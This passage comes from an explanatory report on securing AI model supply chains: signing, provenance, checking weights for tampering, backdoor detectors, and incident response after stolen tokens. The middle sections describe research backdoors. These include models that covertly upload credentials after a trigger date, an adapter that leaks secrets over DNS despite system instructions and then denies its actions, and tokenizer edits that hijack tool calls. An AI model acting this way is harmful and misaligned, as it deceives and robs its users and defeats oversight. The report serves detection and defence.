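The Coalition is less careful about hubs when it says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk that a malicious or compromised distributor alters a model. This is true only for users who verify the signature, require one to be present and know the signer's identity from another source. Signing also doesn't stop a distributor from supplying an older release. If a laboratory releases version 2 of a model to fix a flaw, a thief with write access can restore the files and signature of version 1, and they will pass verification.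 Users can detect the swap only if they know the hash of the current release, or at least its date.

A more basic problem is that malicious code inside a model-signing job could get a valid signature, as it did at TanStack. The Coalition recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter the weights in between. The release machine can then refuse weights that lack a valid signature from the training cluster. An attacker who controls only the engineer's laptop can't produce that signature. But someone who controls the training job can, and someone who controls the release machine can skip the check.

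The signatures on the final snapshot and the published file often cover different bytes, because the laboratory converts the snapshot to another format before release. An outsider with both signatures still can't tell whether the file came from the snapshot. Users of fine-tuned and quantised models have the same problem on a larger scale.

### Linking a derivative to its parent

The original publisher's signature doesn't cover a fine-tuned or quantised copy, so the person who makes the copy has to sign it. An adapter leaves the base model's files unchanged, and their signature remains valid. The adapter still needs its own signature, and two separate signatures don't show that the adapter belongs with that base model.

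The usual proposal is to sign the connection as well. The Coalition for Secure AI makes this the second of its three levels of maturity, after basic signatures and before detailed records that software can check against a company's rules. For the customer-support adapter described earlier, the laboratory could sign the base model, whose manifest has a single combined hash. The engineer would verify that signature before training, then sign a statement containing the hashes of her adapter and the base model. A user would check her signature, read the base model's hash from her statement, and look for the laboratory's signature on that hash.

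These links would be most valuable after an attack. If the laboratory discovered that somebody had altered its base model, it could publish the altered model's hash, and users could search for every signed derivative that lists it. At present they would have to rely on unsigned metadata, which is often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models listed a base model. Some of the rest were not derived from another model, so the share of derivatives without a link is unknown.

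A fine-tuner can sign a statement linking her model to a base model, but the signature doesn't show that the statement is true. She could train on a different base model and name the laboratory's, and because repeating a training run rarely produces exactly the same model, nobody could easily prove the claim false. The signature does keep her from denying that she made the claim, and users who catch her lying can stop trusting her other models.

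Quantisation allows a stronger check because other people can repeat it. Liu and Tsai object to simply having the quantiser sign the finished file, since a dishonest quantiser can validly sign a tampered file. They want the quantiser to sign a list of the inputs instead: the original weights, the exact settings, the calibration file, the build environment, and other components such as the chat template. Independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves.

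Their experiments show that such a list has to include the processor type and compiler settings. Builds of the same conversion program for two kinds of processor produced different bytes for three of four quantisation types. Turning off one compiler setting, which controls how the program rounds certain calculations, made the bytes identical for all four. This had a negligible effect on the small model they tested, whose perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 10.744 to 10.750. As of September 2026, the conversion program llama.cpp did not turn this setting off by default.

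The calibration file was harder to reproduce. It records how much each group of weights matters, based on running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recreated one from the same text, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published file, and using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to share the calibration file and include its hash. Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the model during conversion, not that the original weights were safe.

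People working on the format also disagree about how much one signature should cover. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal by the developer ralphbean on the project's GitHub page, would keep build records and component lists outside the model's own signature. If the signature covered a shared file of these records, adding a security scan a year later would invalidate the signature. But an attacker can delete a separate record without invalidating the signature, so users would need a rule that rejects models without the records they require. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by the same developer, ties each record to the model's combined hash so that the record can stay with the model when companies copy it between registries.

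Sharif goes further in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. It proposes a chain of signatures from the training data, through fine-tuning and quantisation, to each answer the model gives. This would also protect against a server that loads a different model from the one it advertises, which signed files alone can't prevent. But every company along the chain would have to take part, and few publishers have yet signed even the files they release. It makes more sense to start with the few dozen accounts that publish most of the popular quantised models. If these accounts signed their files and listed their inputs, a large share of local users could check the models they run.

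## Checking whether weights have been altered

When an attacker has had write access to a training machine or a repository, the owner needs to know whether the model is still the one she made. A signature from before the break-in would show whether the files had changed, but few publishers sign their models, and an attacker who controlled the signing job could have signed altered files. Without a signature she can trust, she has to compare the files with other copies and test how the model behaves.

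### What an attacker can change

| What the attacker changed | Trace in the published files | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different numbers in one or more tensors, and a new hash for the large file that holds them | Older copies, and the snapshot that the training job saved |
| Tokenizer | A changed entry in a small text file, or in a GGUF file's metadata | The base model's tokenizer |
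| Configuration | A changed line in a small text file | The repository's history |
| Training data | None that stands out, because the weights really are what the training run produced | The dataset's earlier hash, storage logs, and the examples themselves |

Poisoned training data is the hardest of these to find afterwards. If the attacker restores the original dataset after the run, the only direct trace may be an entry in the storage logs.

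### Tokenizer tampering

A tokenizer also uses a table to turn the numbers a model produces back into text. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, May 2026), written for HiddenLayer, showed how much an attacker can do by changing one entry in that table while leaving the weights of the model, Microsoft's Phi-4, unchanged.

One edit routed every web address the model wrote through a server the attacker chose. Another turned a request to list files into a command that deleted a file of secrets. A third added an extra tool call to each one the model made, and the extra call sent the machine's environment variables to the attacker. The attacker's server replied with an instruction not to mention the extra call, so the user saw only the result she had asked for.

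The attack works on safetensors, GGUF and ONNX (another common model format), and any fine-tune of the altered copy inherits the change.

According to *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026), HiddenLayer confirmed that month that no public scanner looked for this kind of tampering. But a text comparison with the base model's vocabulary shows a changed entry in seconds. NVIDIA points out that tokenizers are plain text and usually stay the same when developers retrain a model. A fine-tune's vocabulary should therefore match its base model's, apart from any tokens the developer added on purpose. With a GGUF file, someone has to extract the vocabulary before comparing it.

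NVIDIA also says each string should correspond to exactly one number, but common software doesn't enforce this. Checking for duplicates would catch a careless edit, but not an attacker who replaced an entry with a string that appears nowhere else.

### What researchers have planted in weights

In 2023, PoisonGPT was an early public demonstration of altered weights. Mithril Security, a French company, edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a misspelt version of EleutherAI's name. The model answered other questions much as before, and its accuracy on one benchmark changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

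PoisonGPT only gave a wrong answer, but newer experiments have altered agents to take harmful actions. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to behave normally until the date in their instructions reached 2026, and from then on to add a tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The models made this call on at least 99.6% of 1,000 test requests with the trigger date and at most 0.6% of those without it. When the models ran without random sampling, none of their replies mentioned the upload.

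Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 versions of the smaller model with different amounts of poisoned data. The backdoor never appeared with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. Adding more clean data didn't prevent it. Someone checking a suspect dataset therefore has a fair chance of sampling a poisoned example. If 1,000 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The person checking still has to recognise it, and other backdoors may need fewer poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 documents planted a simpler one.

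In October 2026, JFrog researchers Haryati and Zychlinski tested whether a sandbox would contain such a model. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), they trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B that made the model steal one secret from its environment at the start of a conversation if it could run shell commands. The model sent the secret out through DNS, the system that finds the network address for a domain name. Many sandboxes that block web traffic still allow DNS lookups.

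The main test combined five tool-call formats with nine sandbox set-ups, and the model behaved as its makers intended in all 45 cases. No theft took place in 20 of these cases, where the intended result was silence or a quiet failure, for example because the sandbox was offline or the model had no shell.

| Further test | Result |
|---|---|
| System instructions that forbade such commands | The model ran the theft command in 20 of 20 trials |
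| Direct questions about what it had run | No admission in 10 trials |
| A firewall that blocked everything except DNS | The secret got out in 5 of 6 formats |
| A tool-call format absent from training | The model stole the secret in 2 of 9 set-ups |
| The original model without the adapter | No attempt in 24 cases |
| Ordinary chat and coding tasks | 12 of 12 correct, against 11 of 12 for the original |

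These numbers come from one model at one size, with a fake secret, one agent program and six opening messages. The theft also failed when the DNS server answered only for approved domains. Haryati and Zychlinski didn't run weight-based backdoor detectors on the model, so the study gives little evidence about how hard it would be for such detectors to find the backdoor. The study shows that chatting with a downloaded model is a poor test of an agent, because the model never attempted the theft without a shell.

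### Comparing hashes

The easiest check is to hash every file and compare the hashes with those of a copy that the attacker couldn't reach. An offline backup is best. A colleague or user who downloaded the model before the break-in may also have a clean copy, and two such copies from unrelated people are better than one. Hugging Face lists a SHA-256 hash for each large file in every revision, so the owner can compare the current files with an older revision without downloading either.

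If all the hashes match, the files are the same as in the older copy. The owner still has to be sure that the copy was made before the attacker gained access. Investigators often discover that the attacker got in earlier than they first thought, so it is worth comparing the files with the oldest available copy as well as the latest.

Hashes can differ even when no one has tampered with the weights. Saving the same weights with another program, or splitting them into files of a different size, changes the hashes without changing any of the weights.

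### Comparing tensors

A tensor comparison ignores such differences. A program loads each tensor from both copies and checks whether the numbers are identical. It should allow no tolerance, since a small edit could go undetected. If one copy uses 32-bit numbers and the other 16-bit, the owner first has to convert the 32-bit copy to 16-bit by the same method used for the original release.

Take a matrix with 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns, a size found in some models with 70 billion parameters. It holds

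8,192 × 28,672 = 234,881,024 numbers,

or roughly 0.3% of the model. If an attacker changes just one of them, the comparison finds it and names the matrix. Reading both 140-gigabyte copies from a drive that delivers 2 gigabytes a second takes 140 seconds. A model of this kind has about 720 tensors, so if 719 are identical and one is different, somebody has almost certainly edited it on purpose.

If the owner has fully fine-tuned the model, comparing it with the base model no longer singles out tampering. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that full fine-tuning spreads its changes over every weight. Almost all 720 tensors will therefore differ from the base model's, whether or not an attacker touched any of them.

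A developer should compare the published model with the final snapshot from her own training job. The two should match exactly, but a match is only good evidence if the attacker couldn't also have changed the snapshot. Adapters are easier to check because training them leaves the base weights unchanged. Any difference in the base weights is therefore suspicious, and only the small adapter file needs further study.

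If the attacker had access to the machine during training, there may be no clean snapshot to compare against. Pallakonda and colleagues propose training a second model with the same recipe and clean data, then measuring how far each model's weights have moved from the base model's. By their measure, the poisoned model had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean one at 4 billion parameters and about 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. They seem to have trained only one clean model of each size, so it isn't clear how much two harmless training runs would differ. The method also requires an extra training run. An owner who can do that, and trusts the data, might as well publish the new model and discard the suspect one.

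The differences can also show what a fine-tune has learned. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the main directions of change between a base model and its fine-tune correspond to newly learned behaviours. In ordinary commercial models, these included solving mathematical problems and using emoji. This helps an investigator work out what a fine-tune was for, but she still has to decide which behaviours belong in the model.

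### Repeating a conversion

A quantised file has different numbers from its original, so neither hashes nor an exact tensor comparison can show that one came from the other. The owner can repeat the conversion from trusted weights on a clean machine and compare the output with the suspect file. Liu and Tsai showed experimentally that this can reproduce a GGUF file exactly when all the settings are known. The same approach works for an adapter merged into its base model.

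Popular quantised models are worth checking by repeating the conversion because, as Pallakonda and colleagues point out, whoever makes them could add a backdoor. This check finds such a change even if nobody knows the trigger.

If the exact settings are missing, a looser check is possible. In the simplest GGUF types, where each weight w becomes a scale s times a code q, the program rounds to the nearest code. The restored weight should therefore differ from the original by no more than about half the scale:

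|w − s × q| ≤ s / 2.

In simple quantization with a scale of 0.002, rounding should change a weight by at most about 0.001, so a difference well above that needs an explanation. More elaborate quantization types can exceed this limit for harmless reasons. An attacker could also stay within the limit by spreading small changes over billions of weights, so this check is much weaker than an exact match.

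### Testing behaviour

If the owner has no clean version to compare with, they have to run the model to check for tampering. Ordinary benchmarks are nearly useless for this check because they are unlikely to include the trigger. In *SilentCall*, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models had average scores over 18 benchmarks that ranged from 0.1 points below the unmodified model's to 0.6 points above it.

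Sampling more randomly than usual can expose the hidden behaviour. At a high randomness setting, the *SilentCall* models made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of prompts that didn't contain the trigger, while clean models never did so in 12,000 trials. At a 2% rate, a test with 200 prompts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one such call. However, the researchers searched the output for a command they already knew, whereas an owner would have to notice an unfamiliar one.

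*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models' answers back to them as new prompts. Across six backdoored models, the method found a trigger in 23 of 1,067 rounds, with 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. Each round depends on the last, and the detection rate for one model was 7%, over three times the average. If rounds were instead independent and every model equally easy to test, 50 rounds would catch a backdoor 66% of the time and wrongly flag a clean model 8% of the time.

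Tests should also cover the model's behaviour with and without tools, on the first message and later ones, and under different dates and instructions. Haryati and Zychlinski found that the prompts in an earlier version of their test all used similar wording, so the test had approved a model whose behaviour depended on how the instructions were worded.

The owner can also watch what the model does in use. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier flags suspicious calls, and a second language model reads the conversation to judge whether the user's request justified them. At the false-alarm rate they measured, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would trigger about nine false alarms, which one person could review.

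### Backdoor detectors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects the model's outputs under 510 sampling settings. It then picks out recurring strings and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. A string is probably a trigger if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and the answers become less varied and very different from usual. The scanner doesn't need to find the complete trigger, because a fragment often sets off the behaviour.

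*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger in a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. It then compares these scores with those of a few clean fine-tunes, because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions. The word or fragment that stands out most is the suspected trigger. *TokenScanner* (2026) also searches a whole vocabulary, but it checks adapters for image-generating models.

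The Microsoft figures in the table come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Method | Detected | False alarms | Did the test use unseen attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, on models that give a fixed reply to the trigger | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models | Partly: the scanner didn't know the triggers, but Microsoft had planted backdoors of a known kind |
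| Khilar's method, on two small language models | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models, in a separate detection test | Yes: Khilar designed the triggers after fixing the method |
| TokenScanner, on image-model adapters | 96.55% | 10.95% | Partly: it needs no examples of backdoored adapters, but the seven attack settings are from research |
| The *SilentCall* tool-call monitor | All malicious calls among 10,007 | 1.73% of legitimate calls | Only one: the classifier had never seen the malicious command, but every attack used the same one |

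Some of these samples are very small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other types of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model that reacted to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor. This didn't test the complete scanner, but the weakness is probably real because a topic has no fixed wording for the model to memorise.

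Khilar then designed attacks against the new method. Attackers who knew what it measures could hide the trigger in all 24 models of two further tests, and in most of them the backdoor still worked perfectly. The method is also untested on models much larger than a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

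The largest independent tests come from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes rounds in which teams submitted detectors for testing on hidden sets of models. Detectors that search for triggers had AUCs from 0.61 to 1.00, and two teams reached 1.00 in the round on large language models in April 2024. The report still calls today's language models an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The programme gave researchers sample datasets, so the hidden models didn't necessarily contain new kinds of attack.

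Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will find. Khilar notes that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, and that backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning may be easier to find. A thief with write access to a repository could use either method to plant a backdoor.

The probability that a model has been altered, given a detector's result, depends partly on how likely tampering was beforehand. Suppose a detector has TokenScanner's error rates, and the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the intruder planted a backdoor. An alarm raises that chance to about 49%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.4%. On a hub, where backdoors are probably far rarer, nearly all alarms would be false, as with the template scanner described earlier. The detector is therefore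 much more useful after a known break-in than for routine screening, as long as the attack resembles those it was tested on.

The owner can't work out from an alarm how to repair the model. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues say completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. Going back to a clean copy is much safer than trying to fix the altered one.

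### How likely altered weights are

The experiments show that planting behaviour in weights is practical and takes little time or hardware. Haryati and Zychlinski needed about three hours on one Apple computer. But these are laboratory results, and the researchers chose the victim's set-up as well as the attack.

None of the known incidents involved altering the weights of an established release. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious files on Hugging Face that ran system commands as soon as someone loaded them. The fake privacy filter that HiddenLayer found led to an infostealer. In both cases, the attackers used models to get onto a machine.

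Even a model that steals secrets is a poor tool for an ordinary thief. The thief has to train it first, and it works only if the victim uses it as an agent, gives it a shell and leaves something valuable within its reach. Someone with write access to a repository can get a similar result by editing one line of the tokenizer, so the small text files are a likelier target than the weights.

Altering the weights makes more sense for an attacker who knows that a company checks its text files and accepts only safetensors. As a rough guess, fewer than one in twenty intruders with write access to a model would change its weights, but nobody has the data to check this.

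Everyone who has had a break-in should compare hashes and text files, which takes minutes, and repeat any conversion that ran on the affected machine. Backdoor detectors take more time and skill, but they are worth using when the attacker had access during training and no clean snapshot exists, particularly if the model will run commands on machines that hold credentials.

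## Responding when a machine or credential has been taken

Checking the weights comes fairly late in the response to a break-in. The owner first has to cut off the attacker. The obvious way to do this is to cancel the stolen token, but some malware deletes the owner's files when that happens.

### The order of the steps

The order below extends the one that Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, recommended after a worm hit npm in August 2026.

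1. Isolate the machine. Turn off Wi-Fi and unplug the network cable so that the malware can't send anything more. Leave the power on, because the memory may hold evidence.
2. Preserve evidence. Copy the disk, the malware's own files and any logs that will soon expire. Someone who cleans up first destroys the record of what the attacker did.
3. Stop any malware that reacts to revocation, and remove the editor and agent settings that would restart it.
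4. Revoke sessions and tokens from a clean device, because malware on the infected one could steal the replacements. End the sessions first, since a thief who is still logged in can create new tokens as fast as the owner deletes old ones. Creating a new token usually doesn't cancel the old one.
5. Freeze publishing. Pause release jobs and suspend colleagues' write access until it is clear which accounts are safe. In May, OpenAI temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy its code.
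6. Audit every release since the earliest date on which the attacker could have had access. If the attacker can still upload, the audit may be out of date before it is finished.
7. Restore files from a copy made before that date, after checking their hashes.
8. Notify users. A short warning should go out as soon as the owner knows that a bad file is public, even if the audit isn't finished.

Attackers can still get in if even one credential isn't replaced. Gridinsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware* cites a statement by the software company Grafana that it missed one workflow token when replacing its credentials, and that attackers used that token to copy private repositories.

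New credentials can leak too. Kurmi found that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm adds a workflow disguised as a code-quality check to GitHub repositories. One version of the workflow runs at every push and saves all the repository's secrets in a file that anyone with read access can download. If the owner stores new secrets before deleting this workflow, the next push exposes them. She should check every branch on GitHub, because the worm makes its commits through GitHub's servers and the copy on her laptop may not show them.

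The August worm used the same editor and agent settings as Mini Shai-Hulud to run when someone opened a copied repository, so investigators can also infect their own machines. It is safer to read a suspicious repository as plain text on a disposable machine. Marinho also advises rebuilding any machine on which the malware ran, since a list of known malicious files may be incomplete.

### Malware that waits for a revocation

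Two companies' analyses of Mini Shai-Hulud's code support the reports that revoking a token could delete files. Kurmi published part of a script that installs a monitor on the victim's computer. The script takes a stolen GitHub token and a command to run later as inputs. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* shows the command the malware supplied, which deletes the user's entire home folder. The monitor checks every 60 seconds whether the token still works and runs the command if GitHub rejects it. The monitor stops after 24 hours.

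Kurmi also found that the worm creates an npm token with a threat in its description to wipe the owner's computer if she revokes it. The published monitor code checks a GitHub token, so revoking only the npm token might not trigger a wipe, but Kurmi advises isolating the machine and copying its disk before revoking it. Neither company describes a computer that lost its files, and Infinum found no infected machines of its own.

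The August worm, which spread from the keyv and cacheable packages to more than 440 others, installed a similar monitor. Marinho explains that this one gets its command from the attacker, who can change it at any time, so nobody can predict what a revocation would do.

Advice differs on whether to disconnect the machine first. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, recommends disabling the monitor while the machine is still online. Marinho recommends disconnecting it immediately, because the monitor acts only when GitHub sends a rejection, and a disconnected machine receives no reply. Marinho's order is better for the May and August versions because it also stops the theft of data. The disconnection should be complete, because a company proxy that blocks GitHub with an error page might send the kind of response that triggers the monitor.

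NewMaxx's caution comes from an earlier, November 2025 version of the worm, which destroyed files when it could reach neither GitHub nor npm. Disconnecting an infected machine could have triggered this, so no single order of steps is safe against every version. If the infected system is a virtual machine, pausing it stops all its programs at once and can save its memory. On a laptop, the best protection is a recent backup that the laptop can't delete.

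These traps don't justify leaving a stolen write token active for hours. Copying a one-terabyte disk at 500 megabytes a second takes about 33 minutes, and a thief could upload a new model in that time. Once the infected machine is offline, a colleague can revoke the tokens from another device while the copying continues. The machine has to stay offline until somebody has removed the monitor or erased the disk. The colleague should also check that the same token isn't on a second infected machine.

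Large teams need to coordinate their response. Before changing any credentials, Infinum told all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop programs on their own. It then used its device-management software to scan every computer for the malware, which was faster and safer than asking people to check their own.

If an attacker is uploading files, the owner should revoke the hub token even if nobody can reach the infected laptop. The known monitors check GitHub tokens, so revoking a hub token probably wouldn't trigger them. If it did, one person would lose files that a backup may restore, while a poisoned model could harm thousands of users. There is also no need to wait before replacing secrets used on temporary build machines. NewMaxx, citing Wiz, says the May monitor doesn't run on those machines, and Kurmi recommends replacing build-service secrets immediately.

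### A token stolen on Monday and found on Thursday

Suppose a small company publishes 20 models. At 14:00 on Monday, an engineer installs a poisoned package, and the malware copies her hub write token. She reads a warning about the package at 09:00 on Thursday. The company's backup from Sunday night includes a list of every repository's commits.

She disconnects her laptop at 09:05. Ten minutes later a colleague, whose computer never had the package, ends her sessions and revokes her tokens. He pauses all release jobs by 09:30. At 10:30 he finds a commit that nobody in the company made. It changed one model's chat template at 02:00 on Tuesday. Another employee corrected the model's README on Wednesday, so the newest commit has a familiar name, but every download since Tuesday has included the malicious template. He restores Sunday's template at 11:00.

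The bad template was public for 57 hours. If the model normally gets 2,400 downloads a day, that comes to about 5,700 downloads. Anyone who had pinned an older revision still received the clean template, and a single build job may account for hundreds of the downloads.

The table lists what the company should check next.

| Question | Where to look | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which commits did the thief make? | The hub's commit list, compared with Sunday's | Who made them, because a thief using Git can fake names and dates |
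| Did the thief copy private models? | The hub's access logs, if the company's plan includes them | Everything, if there are no such logs. The company should then assume the thief copied them |
| Who downloaded the bad revision? | Download counts, and the list of approved users if the model is access-restricted | The names of people who downloaded a public model |
| Which derivatives used it? | Base-model metadata on models published since Tuesday, and replies from known quantisers | Derivatives that name no base model or the wrong one |
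| Which caches contain it? | Local cache folders, which Hugging Face's tools name by commit hash, and the request logs of company mirrors | Copies that somebody moved or renamed, unless a search by file hash finds them |
| Which container images include it? | Build logs since Tuesday, and the hashes of files inside the images | Images that outside users built |
| Which servers loaded it? | Records of when each copy of the service started and which revision it fetched | Servers whose logs have expired |

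The search has to extend past 11:00 on Thursday, because a build job that reuses a cached download could put the bad template into a new container image on Friday.

The company also has to decide how far back to look. The August monitor stored the time it started, but it deleted its files after about a day, so this record could be gone by Thursday. The engineer's terminal history or the logs of a package mirror might show when she installed the package. If they don't, the audit should start when the malicious version first appeared on the registry, or earlier if the token could have leaked another way. Infinum planned to review its cloud logs from 29 April, almost two weeks before the TanStack attack.

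The file-deleting monitor would probably have stopped by Thursday too. The company should still check for it, because the altered agent settings could have restarted the malware after that.

### Why OpenAI waited to revoke its certificate

Revoking the engineer's write token interrupts only the company's own uploads. Revoking a signing certificate can also stop users' software from working.

OpenAI faced this problem in May 2026, after Mini Shai-Hulud reached repositories that held its signing certificates. macOS checks an app's certificate and whether Apple has notarised the app, meaning Apple has scanned and approved it. OpenAI immediately arranged to block new notarisations with the affected credentials, but delayed revoking the certificate until 12 June, 30 days after its announcement. A thief could still have signed a fake ChatGPT app during that month, but macOS would have blocked it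 by default because it wasn't notarised.

OpenAI delayed revoking the certificate, which gave people time to update. Immediate revocation could have prevented users from downloading genuine OpenAI apps or opening them for the first time. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse. It had also delayed revocation after the Axios attack, with a deadline of 8 May.

Security Boulevard's *OpenAI urges macOS users to update after TanStack supply chain attack* (2026) points out that the compromised certificates remained in use during the delay, and tells users not to wait for the deadline. A user could also override the macOS warning, and attackers are good at persuading people to do so. OpenAI's decision to delay still seems reasonable, because the block on notarisation left few ways to misuse the certificates.

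A model publisher usually has no equivalent of notarisation, so if a thief copies the private key that signs its models, users who check signatures may accept a malicious model with no further warning. The publisher should withdraw the key the same day, even though this disrupts verification of its older models. Until it has signed those models again, it can list their hashes on its website so that users can still verify them.

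### Restoring the files and reaching the copies

The fictional company should restore the template by adding a new commit to the existing repository. Deleting the repository would remove evidence and break downloads for everyone who had pinned a good revision. But the bad revision remains available by its commit hash, so the company should save a copy and then ask the hub to remove that revision.

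Removing a file from the hub leaves every downloaded copy in place. A server that has already loaded a model with a bad template will keep using that template until somebody replaces it. Apple can make Macs reject apps signed with a revoked certificate, but a model hub has no such control over the computers that run its models. The model's developer can only tell users what to look for and rely on them to remove it.

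Mistral's notice about its infected packages is a good example. It lists every affected version and when each group was available, along with the hashes, file names and network addresses that might reveal the malware. Mistral tells users to search lockfiles and stored copies as well as installed packages. The notice also includes a dated list of revisions, one of which corrected the severity of the npm packages after Mistral had studied them further.

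A model publisher's notice should contain the following:

- **Affected files:** the repository, the bad commit and the SHA-256 hash of each altered file, with the hashes of the correct versions.
- **Exposure window:** the start and end times, with the time zone, and how the publisher established them.
- **Indicators:** signs that the malicious file did something, such as a command in the model's answers or a connection to a particular address.
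- **What to do:** which copies to replace, and when users should also change their credentials.
- **What the publisher has not checked:** for example, "We have compared all 20 models with Sunday's backup. We have not yet checked our datasets."

The notice should list what the company has not checked, which is the easiest part to leave out because it makes the company look unprepared. If the notice doesn't mention the datasets, users may assume they are safe. The company should also publish the notice on its own website, because a thief who still has access to the hub could edit or delete the copy there.

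Even a good notice can't show customers what happened on their own systems. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, argues that companies using AI systems should keep their own record of how a supplier's incident affected them. Sharma gives the deadline for OpenAI's Mac updates as 26 June, while OpenAI's notice of 13 May gives it as 12 June. OpenAI may have extended the deadline, which is another reason for notices to record changes with their dates.

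### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected hardware. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, but most of its other rules don't start until December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. TechTarget says severe incidents include those that introduce malicious code into a product, so a poisoned release could easily count.

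Article 14 of the Act requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is instead due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. If the Act covers the fictional company's model and the company became aware of the incident when it was discovered at 10:30 on Thursday, the early warning is due by 10:30 on Friday and the fuller notification by 10:30 on Sunday. The company must also inform affected users.

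Companies file these reports with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national response team through one online platform, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The duties also cover products that were on the market before the Act applied, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that they continue after the maker stops supporting a product. The law firm suggests reporting voluntarily when it isn't clear whether an event qualifies.

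The reporting duties are narrower for open-source software than NCSC Ireland's phrase "all entities" suggests. Someone who shares such software without any commercial activity generally falls outside the Act, but a company that publishes free software as part of its business can still be a manufacturer. The Act also has a category for open-source software stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that provide sustained support for software meant for commercial use. Article 24 requires stewards to report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development, and to report severe incidents that affect the development systems they provide. Article 64 exempts stewards from fines.

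It is less clear how the Act applies to open-weight models. Its definition of software refers to computer code, so a repository containing only safetensors files may not qualify, while an app that includes the model clearly would. The Act counts a model as open-source only if its source code is openly shared and its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it. Many open-weight models are free to download but don't meet both conditions.

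Article 55 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Open-source publishers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules, but not from this duty. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier training calculation used 7.2 × 10²³, about one-fourteenth of that, so Article 55 would not normally require its publisher to report incidents.

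Sharma notes that a theft or a poisoned file also isn't automatically a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act's definition covers harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The fictional company's bad template probably wouldn't qualify unless it had led to such harm, but the Cyber Resilience Act might still require a report within a day.
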